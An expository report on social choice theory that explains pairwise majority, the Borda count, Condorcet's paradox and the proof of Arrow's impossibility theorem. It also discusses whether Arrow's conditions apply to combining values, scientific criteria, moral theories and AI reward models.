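# Combining several preference rankings into one: what social choice theory rules out and what it allows

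## The task of combining rankings, and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several rankings of the same options into one. Social choice theory, a field shared between economics and philosophy, studies how to do this, which requirements are reasonable to place on the result, and which of those requirements conflict. The field grew out of the mathematics of elections, and most of its vocabulary is still electoral, but the mathematics requires only a set of options and two or more rankings of them, which need not come from voters.

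Committees face the task most visibly. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article by the economist Kenneth Arrow that opened the modern subject, describes a community of three voters who must choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. A single person can be in much the same position. Someone with several job offers may rank them differently by pay, by how interesting the work is and by distance from her parents, but she must still choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists other cases to which philosophers have applied the same theorems, including scientists choosing between theories by several criteria and people unsure which moral theory is right, when each theory ranks their possible acts differently. The philosopher William MacAskill took up the case of moral uncertainty in 2016.

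Engineers need to combine rankings when they test the same systems on several metrics, because each metric yields its own ranking and readers of the benchmark want a single one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) analyzes this case by replacing the voters in Arrow's framework with metrics.

Designers of AI systems also have to decide what a system should do when people disagree about it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that they should draw on social choice theory. Some designers already combine preferences without having chosen a method. They show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives each output a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues: when people's judgments depend on circumstances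 that nobody recorded, the standard way of fitting such a model amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats this equivalence as known.

### Sources, orderings, profiles and rules

This report calls whatever supplies a ranking a *source*. A source may be a person, a value, a criterion, a moral theory or a model. One kind of source is a *value model*, a simplified description of what someone values, which ranks or scores some or all of the options.

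An *ordering* is a ranking that satisfies two axioms. Write xRy for "x is at least as good as y". Arrow's axioms are then:

- for all x and y, either xRy or yRx (every pair gets compared);
- for all x, y and z, if xRy and yRz, then xRz (the ranking is transitive).

A ranking may contain ties. If xRy and yRx both hold, x and y are tied; if only xRy holds, x is strictly above y. "ABC" means the ordering with A strictly above B and B strictly above C.

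Arrow wanted a whole ordering, even though one often only wants to know what to pick, because choices recur and the available options change. A community that has ordered all the options once can take the highest one still available whenever something drops out, which it could not do if it knew only the winner and the winner became unavailable.

A *profile* is a list of rankings, one from each source. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each admissible profile into one overall comparison of the options. Two procedures that always produce the same output from the same input are therefore the same rule, even if their instructions differ. The overall comparison need not be an ordering, and some well-known rules sometimes fail to produce one.

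Arrow asked for a rule that covers every admissible profile, even though only one profile will ever be the real one, because people settle on a rule before they know what the preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) adds the more practical reason that the inputs may contain errors. Anyone who wants to know whether the result depends on one doubtful ranking has to change that ranking and run the rule again.

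The number of possible rules is enormous. Three options have 13 possible orderings, counting those with ties, so three sources can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A rule that always returns an ordering picks one of the 13 for each profile, so there are 13 to the power of 2,197 possible rules, a number with 2,448 digits. Almost none of them are sensible. Two sensible ones are enough to start with, and both can use *weights*, numbers that set how much each source counts. On a committee, a weight might be the number of members who share a ranking. For someone unsure which moral theory is right, it might be the probability she assigns to each theory.

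*Pairwise majority* compares the options two at a time and places x above y when the sources that prefer x have more total weight than those that prefer y.

The *Borda count* gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, the top one gets 2 points, the middle one 1, and the bottom one 0. It then multiplies each source's points by that source's weight, adds up the results for each option, and orders the options by their totals.

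With only two options the rules always agree. They can part company as soon as there is a third.

### Three value models and three options

Take three value models, M1, M2 and M3, with weights 5, 4 and 2. M1 ranks the options ABC, M2 ranks them BCA and M3 ranks them CBA.

Under pairwise majority, B beats A by 6 to 5, because only M1, with weight 5, prefers A to B, while M2 and M3 prefer B and have a combined weight of 6. M1 and M2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by 9 to 2. M2 and M3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by 6 to 5. The resulting ordering is BCA. B is the *Condorcet winner*, the usual name for an option that beats every other one head to head.

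Under the Borda count, A gets 5 × 2 = 10 points from M1 and nothing from the others. B gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 15. C gets 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. The resulting ranking is BAC.

So both rules put B on top, and they disagree about A and C. The reason is easier to see once one notices that an option's Borda total equals the support it collects across all its pairwise contests. B's 15 is the 6 it got against A plus the 9 it got against C. A lost twice, but narrowly, and collected 5 + 5 = 10. C beat A with 6, then managed only 2 against B. Pairwise majority looks at who won each contest and discards the margin, whereas the Borda count keeps the margins and adds them up. One consequence is that B has a say in how the Borda count orders A and C: remove B from the list and C comes out ahead, 6 to 5. (Arrow's independence condition forbids exactly this sort of dependence.)

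Any two of these models together outweigh the third, since even the two lightest add up to 6 against 5. So as long as the models report no ties, pairwise majority gives the same result with weights 5, 4 and 2 as with one vote each. The Borda result, however, depends on the weights. With equal weights, the totals would be 2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the Borda count too would return BCA.

The cyclic variant of this example changes only M3's ranking, from CBA to CAB.

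| | M3 ranks CBA | M3 ranks CAB |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins, 6 to 5 | A wins, 7 to 4 |
| B against C | B wins, 9 to 2 | B wins, 9 to 2 |
| C against A | C wins, 6 to 5 | C wins, 6 to 5 |
| Pairwise majority | BCA | no ordering |
| Borda totals (A, B, C) | 10, 15, 8 | 12, 13, 8 |
| Borda count | BAC | BAC |

In the variant, pairwise majority places A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is a *cycle*, and it violates the transitivity axiom. Each of the three models has a transitive ranking, but combining them by majority gives a result that is not transitive, which is known as *Condorcet's paradox*. There is also no Condorcet winner, because each option loses to another. Models with weight 6 out of 11 rank C above A, those with weight 9 rank B above C, and those with weight 7 rank A above B.

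The Borda count can't produce a cycle, because it orders options by numerical score. But its result here can be disputed, because it puts B first by a single point over an option that beats B by 7 to 4.

### What a ranking leaves out

Everything so far has used *ordinal* information, meaning the order in which a source places the options but not how much better one option is than the next. Suppose M1 also produces scores. Scores of 100, 99 and 0 for A, B and C would put B close to A, while scores of 100, 1 and 0 would put B close to C. Both sets of scores give the ordering ABC, so both rules above treat them identically.

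Weights do not show how strong a preference is, because M1's weight of 5 applies equally to its close and lopsided comparisons. Borda points do not measure strength either, since B gets 1 point from M1 in both cases because M1 ranks B in the middle each time.

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", utility being the economist's number for how well an option satisfies someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if one person prefers x and another prefers y, there is no saying how much stronger the first preference would have to be to make up for the second. On this view, numbers for strength of preference have no meaningful use even if someone can collect them. The engineer with several metrics has plenty of numbers but faces a similar problem, since someone still has to decide how many milliseconds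 of delay a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Amartya Sen, the economist who did most to develop the subject after Arrow, concluded instead that good social decisions need more information than rankings contain.

### From Condorcet and Borda to Arrow

Both rules date from the Middle Ages. Ramon Llull proposed pairwise majority voting in the thirteenth century or soon after, and Nicolas Cusanus proposed a variant of the Borda count in the fifteenth. Their modern names come from events at the Paris Academy of Sciences in July 1784, which Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reconstructed from the Academy's minutes. On 14 July the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and the Academy's Permanent Secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of majority decisions. On 21 July Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and mathematician from a rival faction,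 read out a memoir. He claimed priority because he said he had presented its ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a trace of that earlier presentation. Condorcet edited the proceedings and put Borda's memoir into the volume then in press, the one for 1781, so the memoir is still often dated 1781. Brian finds no evidence of the great debate between the two men that later writers imagined.

They both criticized the ordinary election, where each voter names one candidate and the most votes win. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates Borda's example against it. Of 21 voters, 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first, so A wins. Yet the other 13 all prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. He proposed awarding 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, which gives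 C 47, B 42 and A 37, reversing the ordinary result. (Points of 2, 1 and 0 give the same order, since every candidate's total drops by the same amount.) He also proved that holding a vote on each pair of candidates and adding up each candidate's votes gives the same result. He advised against this method only because the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 with ten candidates.

In his 1785 book, Condorcet wanted to use the pairwise votes directly, declaring a winner in each. He also found that the majorities can form a cycle. In his example, 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Barnett reports that this contradiction did not put him off the method. Condorcet saw votes as fallible judgments about which option is really best, so he took a cycle as a sign that some of the majorities were mistaken, and spent several pages working out which choice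 was most probably correct.

For the next century and a half, most people who studied the subject, Lewis Carroll among them, examined how a particular rule behaved, as these two had done. Arrow also began with a cycle, and noted that Congress had recently produced a pure case of one over federal aid to schools, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial schools. He also considered a test that economists of his day used, by which state x is better than state y if the people who gain from x could compensate everyone else and still be better off. That test can rank x above y and y above x at the same time. Since two respectable methods had failed in similar ways, Arrow asked whether the problem was specific to those methods. He listed the conditions any acceptable rule should meet and asked which of all the possible rules would meet them. In his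 1950 article and his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he showed that with at least three options and two sources, no rule meets a short list of conditions that each look modest alone.

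## Arrow's theorem and why it holds

Arrow revised his conditions for the 1963 edition of his book, and later writers settled on the versions below. Each comes with a rule that breaks only that condition, so none of the five follows from the other four.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result for every logically possible profile of orderings. Suppose someone uses pairwise majority but accepts only profiles in which at least two of the three value models report the same strict ranking. Any two models outweigh the third, so the result is always the shared ranking, and the other four conditions hold. But the rule has no answer for the running example, where all three rankings differ.
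- *Ordering*: the result compares every pair of options and is transitive. Pairwise majority breaks this condition once it has to accept every profile, because some profiles, such as the cyclic variant, produce a cycle.
- *Pareto condition*: if every source ranks x strictly above y, so does the result. *Arrow's impossibility result*, a textbook chapter, imagines a group that finds one member's opinions so strange that it always adopts the opposite. When that member agrees with everyone else that c is better than d, the group ends up with d above c.
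- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)*: if each source compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the two results compare x and y the same way. The Borda count breaks this. In the running example it puts A above C, by 10 points to 8. Now let M1 change its ranking from ABC to BAC. No model has changed its mind about A and C, but A drops to 5 points, and C, still on 8, moves above it.
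- *No dictator*: there is no source whose strict preferences the result follows for every pair in every profile. A rule that simply copies M1 breaks this.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and finitely many sources, no rule meets all five conditions, so any rule that meets the first four has a dictator. A dictator's ranking need not settle every comparison. If a rule copies M1's ranking but uses M2's to break ties, M1 is still the dictator even though M2 has some influence.

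Arrow considered his conditions value judgments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, although people often call them axioms, which makes them sound beyond dispute. He accepted that some of them are inappropriate for some problems. For example, if several people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only about his own slice, the rule doesn't need to handle people who want less pie.

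### Why the trouble starts at three

With two options, pairwise majority meets all five conditions. Transitivity holds because a cycle needs at least three options, and IIA holds because there are no other options that could affect the result.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved something stronger. Let each source report that x is better, that y is better, or that they are tied, and let the rule return one of the same three answers for every combination of reports. Then majority rule with one vote per source is the only rule that meets three further conditions:

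- anonymity: if sources swap reports with one another, the result stays the same;
- neutrality: if every source reverses its report, the result reverses;
- positive responsiveness: if the result has x above or level with y, and one source then shifts toward x while the others stay put, the new result has x strictly above y.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of sources on each side matters. If the sides are equal, reversing every report leaves these numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse too, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra supporter puts x ahead and more supporters keep it there.

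With two options, majority rule is the only natural rule for anyone who wants equal votes. Applying it to every pair in a longer list leads to Condorcet's paradox. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, credit Amartya Sen with turning May's theorem into an impossibility result in 1970. Sen strengthened neutrality to require that the same pattern of support get the same verdict for any pair of options and in any profile. With three or more options, May's conditions then force majority rule on every pair, so no rule can meet them and always return an ordering.

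Anonymity is a strong requirement, though, and giving three value models weights of 5, 4 and 2 already violates it. In its place, Arrow required only that there be no dictator. His theorem is more troubling because it also covers rules that treat sources, and options, very unequally.

### What independence compares

IIA concerns what one rule returns for two different profiles over the same options. In the Borda example above, M1 moved B up, but B stayed on the list. Deleting B is a different operation, covered by a condition called choice consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a set still be chosen from any subset that contains it. Some papers also call this condition IIA, which has caused much confusion.

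The Borda count can satisfy either idea without the other, depending on how one uses it. If someone computes the Borda ranking of all the options once, and picks the highest one left whenever some drop out, she never violates choice consistency, because the top option in a list is also the top of any shorter list that includes it. But she does violate IIA, as the example showed.

Now suppose she recounts the points whenever the list shrinks. Her choice from any set then depends only on how the sources rank the options in that set, as IIA requires. But in the cyclic variant, B wins among all three options with 13 points to A's 12, and if C drops out, A beats B by 7 to 4. Choosing B from the larger set and A from the smaller one violates choice consistency, so her choices no longer come from a single ordering.

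Arrow's own illustration of IIA added to the confusion. He described an election in which a candidate dies after the votes are in, and said that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But in that example, the set of available candidates changes while every voter's ranking stays the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended him in 1991.

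Some versions of IIA contain a smaller mistake about ties. They apply whenever the same sources rank x *at least as high as* y in both profiles, so they treat a tie and a strict preference for x as the same report. For example, if x is a reform and y is the status quo, everyone might be indifferent between them in one profile and strictly prefer the reform in the other. These versions then require the result to rank the reform at least as high as the status quo in both profiles or in neither. That rules out the sensible policy of reforming only if people think it an improvement, which Arrow's condition allows.

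Even when correctly stated, IIA is the condition with the least obvious justification. Arrow defended it in 1963 by arguing that society can observe people's preferences among the available options but not their preferences about the rest. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied with the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Under IIA, the ranking of Gore and Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also should not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and about whom their preferences were as observable as any others. Mackie's objection succeeds against the argument from observability, but it does not address another argument for IIA, which is that rules violating it tend to reward voters for misreporting their rankings.

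### The proof

The proof below follows the outline of Arrow's 1963 proof. It tracks the power that groups of sources have over the combined ranking and shows that, under the first four conditions, a single source holds all of it.

Call a group *decisive* for x over y if, whenever all its members rank x strictly above y, the result does too, whatever the other sources report. Call it *almost decisive* for x over y if this holds at least when every source outside the group ranks y strictly above x. Almost decisiveness is the weaker property because a group that wins against unanimous opposition could still lose once some opponents change sides. None of the conditions directly forbids this, so the proof has to rule it out.

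**Step 1. A group with power over one pair has power over every pair.** Suppose a group G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third option. Take any profile in which all members of G rank x above z. The aim is to show that the result also ranks x above z.

Construct a second profile. Each member of G now ranks x first, y second and z third. Everyone else puts y first, and leaves x and z in whatever order they had before, tied if they were tied. Any other options can go at the bottom. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule accepts this profile. The argument then runs as follows:

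1. G ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x, so the result has x above y, because G is almost decisive for that pair.
2. Every source ranks y above z, so the result has y above z, by the Pareto condition.
3. The result therefore has x above z, because an ordering is transitive.
4. No source compares x and z differently in the two profiles, so the result for the first profile also has x above z, by IIA.

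So G is decisive for x over z, not just almost decisive, because the other sources could rank x and z in any way.

A similar argument shows that G is decisive for z over y. Let G rank z first, x second and y third, and let everyone else rank x below both z and y. The result has z above x by the Pareto condition and x above y because G is almost decisive for x over y, so it has z above y.

Together, the two arguments let us replace either option in the pair with a third. Power for x over y gives power for x over z, which gives power for y over z, which gives power for y over x, and so on until every pair is covered. *Arrow's impossibility result* calls this contagion, and Sen calls it field expansion. So if G can win one comparison in one special circumstance, it wins every comparison on which its members agree.

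**Step 2: a decisive group contains a smaller one.** Let G be decisive over every pair and have at least two members. Divide it into two parts, G1 and G2, and consider this profile, which unrestricted domain again allows:

| Sources | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | xyz |
| G2 | yzx |
| Everyone else | zxy |

All of G ranks y above z, so the result does too. What does the result do with x and z?

If the combined ranking puts x above z, it agrees with G1 alone, because all the other sources rank z above x. By IIA, it also puts x above z in every other profile where the sources split over x and z in this way. So G1 is almost decisive for x over z, and by step 1 it is decisive over every pair.

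Otherwise the result has z above or level with x, since an ordering compares every pair. It already has y above z, so by transitivity it has y above x. Only G2 ranks y above x, so by the same reasoning G2 is decisive over every pair.

This profile is the general form of the running example's cyclic variant, with A, B and C as x, y and z, M1 as G1, M2 as G2, and M3 as everyone else. If M1 and M2 are jointly decisive, the result has B above C, because both prefer B to C. If it also has A above C, M1 has prevailed against both of the others. If it doesn't, it must have B above A, and M2 has prevailed against both of the others. Pairwise majority gives neither of them this power, but only because it returns a cycle.

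**Step 3: repeat step 2 until one source is left.** By the Pareto condition, the group of all the sources is decisive over every pair. By step 2, any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Because there are finitely many sources, repeating step 2 eventually gives a decisive group of one, and that source is a dictator. So no rule that meets the first four conditions can meet the fifth.

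The proof fails at a different point for each rule in the opening list. Pairwise majority can produce an intransitive ranking, so the step that relies on transitivity fails. Under the Borda count, the result for one profile need not hold for the other. A group that always contradicts one member need not rank y above z, even when every member does. The number of sources matters only in step 3. With infinitely many sources, the splitting may never reach a single one. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) cites a 1972 result by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann that there need not be an individual dictator in this case.

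### Weights do not help

The proof does not involve counting the sources or assuming that they matter equally or are voters. The theorem also covers rules in which M1 matters most.

Weighted pairwise majority illustrates the theorem. If one source holds more than half the weight, it is a dictator. If none does, there is no dictator, and since the rule also meets unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and IIA, it must fail to return an ordering for some profile. With weights of 5, 4 and 2, the rule fails on the cyclic variant. With weights of 6, 3 and 2, it never fails, but only because M1 outweighs the other two combined.

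D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows how few rules the conditions allow. With three sources, three options and no ties, there are 6 to the power of 216 rules that always return an ordering, a number with 169 digits. Only eight remain after he applies IIA, the Pareto condition and a first round of reasoning from transitivity. Three are dictatorships, each copying one particular source. One is majority rule, and another is a "minority rule", which follows the outnumbered source unless all three agree. The last three each contradict one particular source unless all three agree. Any weighted pairwise majority rule that never produces a tie is equivalent to either majority rule or one of the three dictatorships.

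The five candidate rules without a dictator all produce cycles. The cyclic variant produces one under both majority rule and minority rule. The rule that contradicts M1 produces one when M1 ranks the options CBA, M2 ranks them BCA and M3 ranks them CAB. The rule puts A above B and B above C, because M1 ranks each pair the other way and another model disagrees with it. But all three models put C above A, so the result must too, which completes the cycle.

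For larger numbers of sources, D'Antoni gives a recipe for finding a profile that defeats any given rule. It starts with a smallest group that can win a comparison against everyone else. If that group has several members, dividing it in two leads back to the profile in step 2, which produces a cycle. If it is a single source that is not a dictator, then some group without that source can also win a comparison. In the profile for this case, only the single source ranks x above y, only the other group ranks y above z, and everyone ranks z above x. Each source's ranking is transitive, but the combined result is a cycle. D'Antoni tried the recipe on a rule for seven sources, drawn at random from 2^63 candidates, and found a failure within a few steps.

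His proof covers strict rankings only. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the method to rankings with ties and reach a stronger conclusion. If a rule meets all the conditions except transitivity, some profile makes it return a cycle through every option. This matters even to someone who only wants a winner, because a cycle through all of ten options leaves none that could count as first, whereas a cycle among three poor ones could be harmless if another option still beat everything.

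Other recent proofs take different approaches. Bonifacio works with single profiles, calling a profile dictatorial if the result matches some source's ranking and no source with a different ranking can change the result on its own. If a rule meets IIA and has even one non-dictatorial profile, he can rearrange that profile until the result reverses a comparison on which every source agrees, which violates the Pareto condition. *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a geometric proof for two sources and three options and shows that this smallest case implies all the larger ones.

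None of these results shows how often a rule will fail. The theorem guarantees only that every rule fails on at least one profile, so a person who knows that her sources will never produce such a profile does not need to worry about the theorem.

### Samuelson's objection: one profile is enough

Some economists thought the theorem did not apply to their work. In 1938 Abram Bergson had proposed a social welfare function, which ranks states of society using people's preferences and any value judgments one wants to add. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. Arrow presented his problem as largely a restatement of Bergson's, and many readers concluded that he had proved Bergson's function impossible.

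Samuelson replied that Bergson needed a ranking only for the preferences people really have. Of the 2,197 possible profiles for three people and three options, he wrote in 1967, "it could be any one, but it is only one". Ian Little had similarly objected in 1952 that if tastes change, there is a new world and a new order, and no reason to expect the change in the order to correspond to the change in the world. This objection applies directly to IIA, which only links the results for different profiles. With a single profile, IIA has no effect, so step 1 of the proof cannot be carried out.

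In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published versions of the theorem for a single profile. They replaced IIA with *single-profile neutrality*, which requires that if every source compares x with y in the same way as it compares z with w, the result must too. They also needed the profile to be varied enough. In Robert Pollak's 1979 version, every logically possible pattern of rankings over three options has to occur for some three of the actual options. Given this variety, neutrality and the Pareto condition imply that the result agrees with one particular source on every pair where that source has a strict preference.

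The case of two sources shows why. Neutrality requires the combined ranking to settle every disagreement between them in the same way, either for the first source, for the second, or as a tie. It can't always be a tie. Suppose the first source prefers both c and d to x, the second prefers x to both, and both sources prefer c to d. If c and d were each tied with x, they would be tied with each other, but the Pareto condition puts c above d. So the same source wins every disagreement. Fleurbaey and Mongin take this argument from Samuelson, who used it in 1977 to show how close neutrality is to dictatorship and called the neutrality axiom gratuitous.

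Samuelson objected to neutrality on ethical as well as mathematical grounds. He used an example about redistributing chocolate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one with the same structure. Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter is against it. If Paul is the rich one instead and the same transfer is proposed, Paul is still for it and Peter is still against it, so neutrality requires the same verdict in both cases. Samuelson said that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

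This is a good objection to the single-profile theorems, but it also applies to Arrow's theorem, which Samuelson did not want. IIA alone would let a rule approve the first transfer and reject the second, because it does not restrict how the verdict on one pair of options relates to the verdict on another. Adding unrestricted domain, ordering and the Pareto condition rules this out, because, as Step 1 showed, a group with power over one pair then has the same power over every other pair, whatever the options are. This is effectively neutrality. Sen pointed out in 1977 that anyone who objects to neutrality, and to the conditions that lead to it, is also objecting to Arrow's theorem. Samuelson went on rejecting neutrality while praising IIA, a position that Fleurbaey and Mongin find close to inconsistent.

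Fleurbaey and Mongin also think that the argument over one profile or many was a distraction. If Bergson's function can start from any profile, as Samuelson said, then it has an unrestricted domain. It differs from Arrow's function in that its result for one profile places no constraint on its result for another. So Bergson and Samuelson were free to reject IIA, and the theorem does not refute them. But Fleurbaey and Mongin judge the function useless for policy because Bergson and Samuelson never said what form it should take beyond the Pareto condition.

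In the cyclic variant of the running example, no two pairs of options have the same pattern of support, so single-profile neutrality rules out nothing. The models don't all agree on any pair, so the Pareto condition rules out nothing either. All 13 orderings of A, B and C are therefore permissible, which is why considering a single profile can seem to offer an escape from Arrow's theorem, but the conditions give no reason to pick one ordering over another.

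The word "dictator" also means less when there is only one profile. In the original example, M2 ranks the options BCA, the same ranking that pairwise majority returns, so M2 counts as a single-profile dictator despite having less weight than M1. The economist Aanund Hylland saw nothing necessarily wrong with this, since somebody may be on the winning side of every issue. Only a change in the rankings can show whether M2 has special power. When M3 switches to CAB, as in the cyclic variant, the majority puts A above B by 7 to 4, although M2 still prefers B to A.

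## Whether Arrow's conditions fit values, criteria and moral theories

Arrow wrote his conditions with citizens in mind, and a good reason to require a condition when combining voters' rankings may not apply when combining rankings by price, simplicity or honesty. Anyone who combines her own values has to check whether each condition still makes sense, and the theorem is a problem for her only if she wants to keep all five.

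### May's marriage experiment

Kenneth May, whose 1952 theorem singles out majority rule for two options, later replaced voters with criteria. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he tried to explain why people's preferences sometimes cycle when an experimenter asks about one pair of options at a time. He described three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z, to 62 college students. The partners ranked xyz in intelligence, yzx in beauty and zxy in wealth, which is the pattern of the cyclic variant. The students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and had to choose one from each pair.

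Seventeen students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. According to May, they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. This rule amounts to a majority vote among the criteria, so it can produce the kind of cycle known as Condorcet's paradox.

The number 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because students tossing coins would have cycled 25 percent of the time. Three choices between two partners can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles. The direction of the cycles supports May more strongly. Coin tossers would cycle in either direction equally often, but all 17 students cycled in the direction his explanation predicts, and the odds against that happening by chance are about 130,000 to one. Still, a student who followed the majority of criteria on every pair would have cycled, so the other 45 must have done something else, such as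 giving one criterion priority.

Researchers still dispute how often people's preferences really cycle. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13. He counted 341 cycles, and 336 when he repeated the test two months later, but more than 90 percent of the first batch did not recur, so he blamed carelessness and near ties. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders the data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and finds no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. On May's subject, Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between potential partners and found that they rarely cycled. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, disagree. They built pairs of lotteries using the fact that "will probably pay more than" can form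 a cycle, and looked for people whose preferences cycled in the same way.

May's experiment shows how one person's preferences can form a cycle. He read Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect intransitive preferences whenever criteria conflict. That follows only if people combine criteria in a way that meets the other four conditions. His design largely ensured that one of these, IIA, held, because students saw only two partners at a time and the third could hardly affect their choice.

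### Theories, evidence and the divided self

Others have since applied the theorem to further kinds of source. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to the individual decision taker in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. (Two are enough for the theorem.)

In 2011, Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to science, where criteria such as fit to data, simplicity and scope each rank rival theories. If the theorem applies, no acceptable rule combines these rankings into an overall one, and Okasha argued that this threatens the rationality of theory choice. Jacob Stegenga made a parallel argument about evidence in 2013. A medical hypothesis may do well in clinical trials and badly in laboratory work, and on his view the theorem limits how anyone can combine the two kinds of evidence. In 2020, Anandi Hattiangadi used the theorem to argue against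 the idea that the correct interpretation of someone's words is the one that does best overall by several criteria.

All these arguments assume that Arrow's conditions carry over to the new sources, and the first to come under attack was unrestricted domain.

### Whether a value can change its ranking

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises one strand of her argument, a moral criterion can rank any given options in only one way, whereas a person can change her mind about them. This rests on the idea that evaluations supervene on other facts, meaning that two acts cannot differ in how kind they are unless they also differ in some other respect. Visiting a sick friend is kinder than going to the cinema because of what the visit and the film are like. Kindness could not rank them the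 other way while both stayed exactly as they are, so a rule for combining criteria does not need to handle a profile in which it does.

The same goes for moral theories. Utilitarianism cannot rank two acts with given consequences one way today and the other way tomorrow.

If Hurley is right, Arrow's proof fails at its first step, which needs a second profile. In 2015, Michael Morreau gave a similar reason for thinking that the theorem does not apply to theory choice. A theory's simplicity depends on the theory itself, so new experimental results can change how rival theories rank by fit with the data but not how they rank by simplicity.

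Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer answered Stegenga in 2020, also by restricting the domain. They start from confirmational holism, the view that evidence can test a hypothesis only together with others. People usually see this as a difficulty, called the Duhem problem, because a failed prediction does not show which of the hypotheses behind it is wrong. Cresto and Tajer also see a benefit. Stegenga's argument needs the rankings from different kinds of evidence to vary freely, and they cannot do so if holism is true.

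Restricting the domain can make Arrow's theorem harmless without bringing us closer to a sensible rule. Let the three value models stand for criteria of theory choice: M1 for simplicity, M2 for scope and M3 for fit. M1's ranking ABC and M2's ranking BCA stay fixed, while M3 can return any of the 13 orderings. In this example, a rule that always returns BAC meets every condition except unrestricted domain. It meets the Pareto condition because the criteria can all agree only on placing B above C, which the rule does. It meets IIA because its result never changes. No criterion is a dictator, since BAC conflicts with M1 on A and B, with M2 on A and C, and with some of the rankings M3 can return. Yet the rule ranks scientific theories without using the data.

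### Two ways the problem might come back

Arrow wanted a wide domain because we don't know people's preferences, and we can be just as ignorant about values. Someone may be certain that she values loyalty and still not know how three job offers rank in terms of loyalty until she has thought hard about them.

The uncertainty is greater with value models, because a model can be wrong about the value it describes. Suppose the person who built M3 hesitates between CBA and CAB. Under pairwise majority, the first gives BCA and the second gives a cycle. The value behind M3 may allow only one ranking, but until she knows which, she needs a rule that can handle both. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, adds that a rule for combining a person's commitments should work for people with different commitments.

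Arrow's letters A, B and C could also be read as labels that stand for different systems each year, on the grounds that a benchmark has to rank next year's systems as well as this year's. Every new batch of systems would then supply a new profile, even though the metrics themselves had not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against this reading of the letters. It changes the meaning of IIA, which would then require the same verdict on whichever systems are labelled A and B whenever the metrics compare them the same way, however different the systems are.

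Uncertainty is a good reason for a wide domain, but it gives no reason for IIA, which the theorem also needs. If two profiles are two guesses about the same fixed value, C's position can be evidence of how far A is ahead of B. When M1's builder revises ABC to ACB, she moves C between A and B, which may mean that A's lead over B is bigger than she had thought. A rule that uses this evidence violates IIA, but using it seems reasonable.

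The single-profile theorems look more threatening to values, because they don't require any ranking to change. Morreau himself argued in 2014 that they might sometimes apply to theory choice. But they apply only if the profile is varied enough. In Robert Pollak's version, three criteria would have to produce all 2,197 possible patterns of rankings over three options. Since 14 options yield only 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 ordered triples, at least 15 options are necessary. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone choosing among three job offers, but it may apply to someone who wants to rank every act open to her, or every theory that scientists might propose.

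They also need neutrality. Samuelson's complaint about transfers between rich and poor is weaker when the rankings come from criteria, because anyone who cares about equality can add it as a criterion. But neutrality still ignores how much better one option is than another on each criterion. Suppose one theory is slightly simpler than its rival and fits the data far worse, while another is far simpler than its rival and fits slightly worse. Neutrality requires the same verdict in both cases if the other criteria line up the same way, which few scientists would accept. Hurley rejected the single-profile conditions too, arguing that they also conflict with supervenience.

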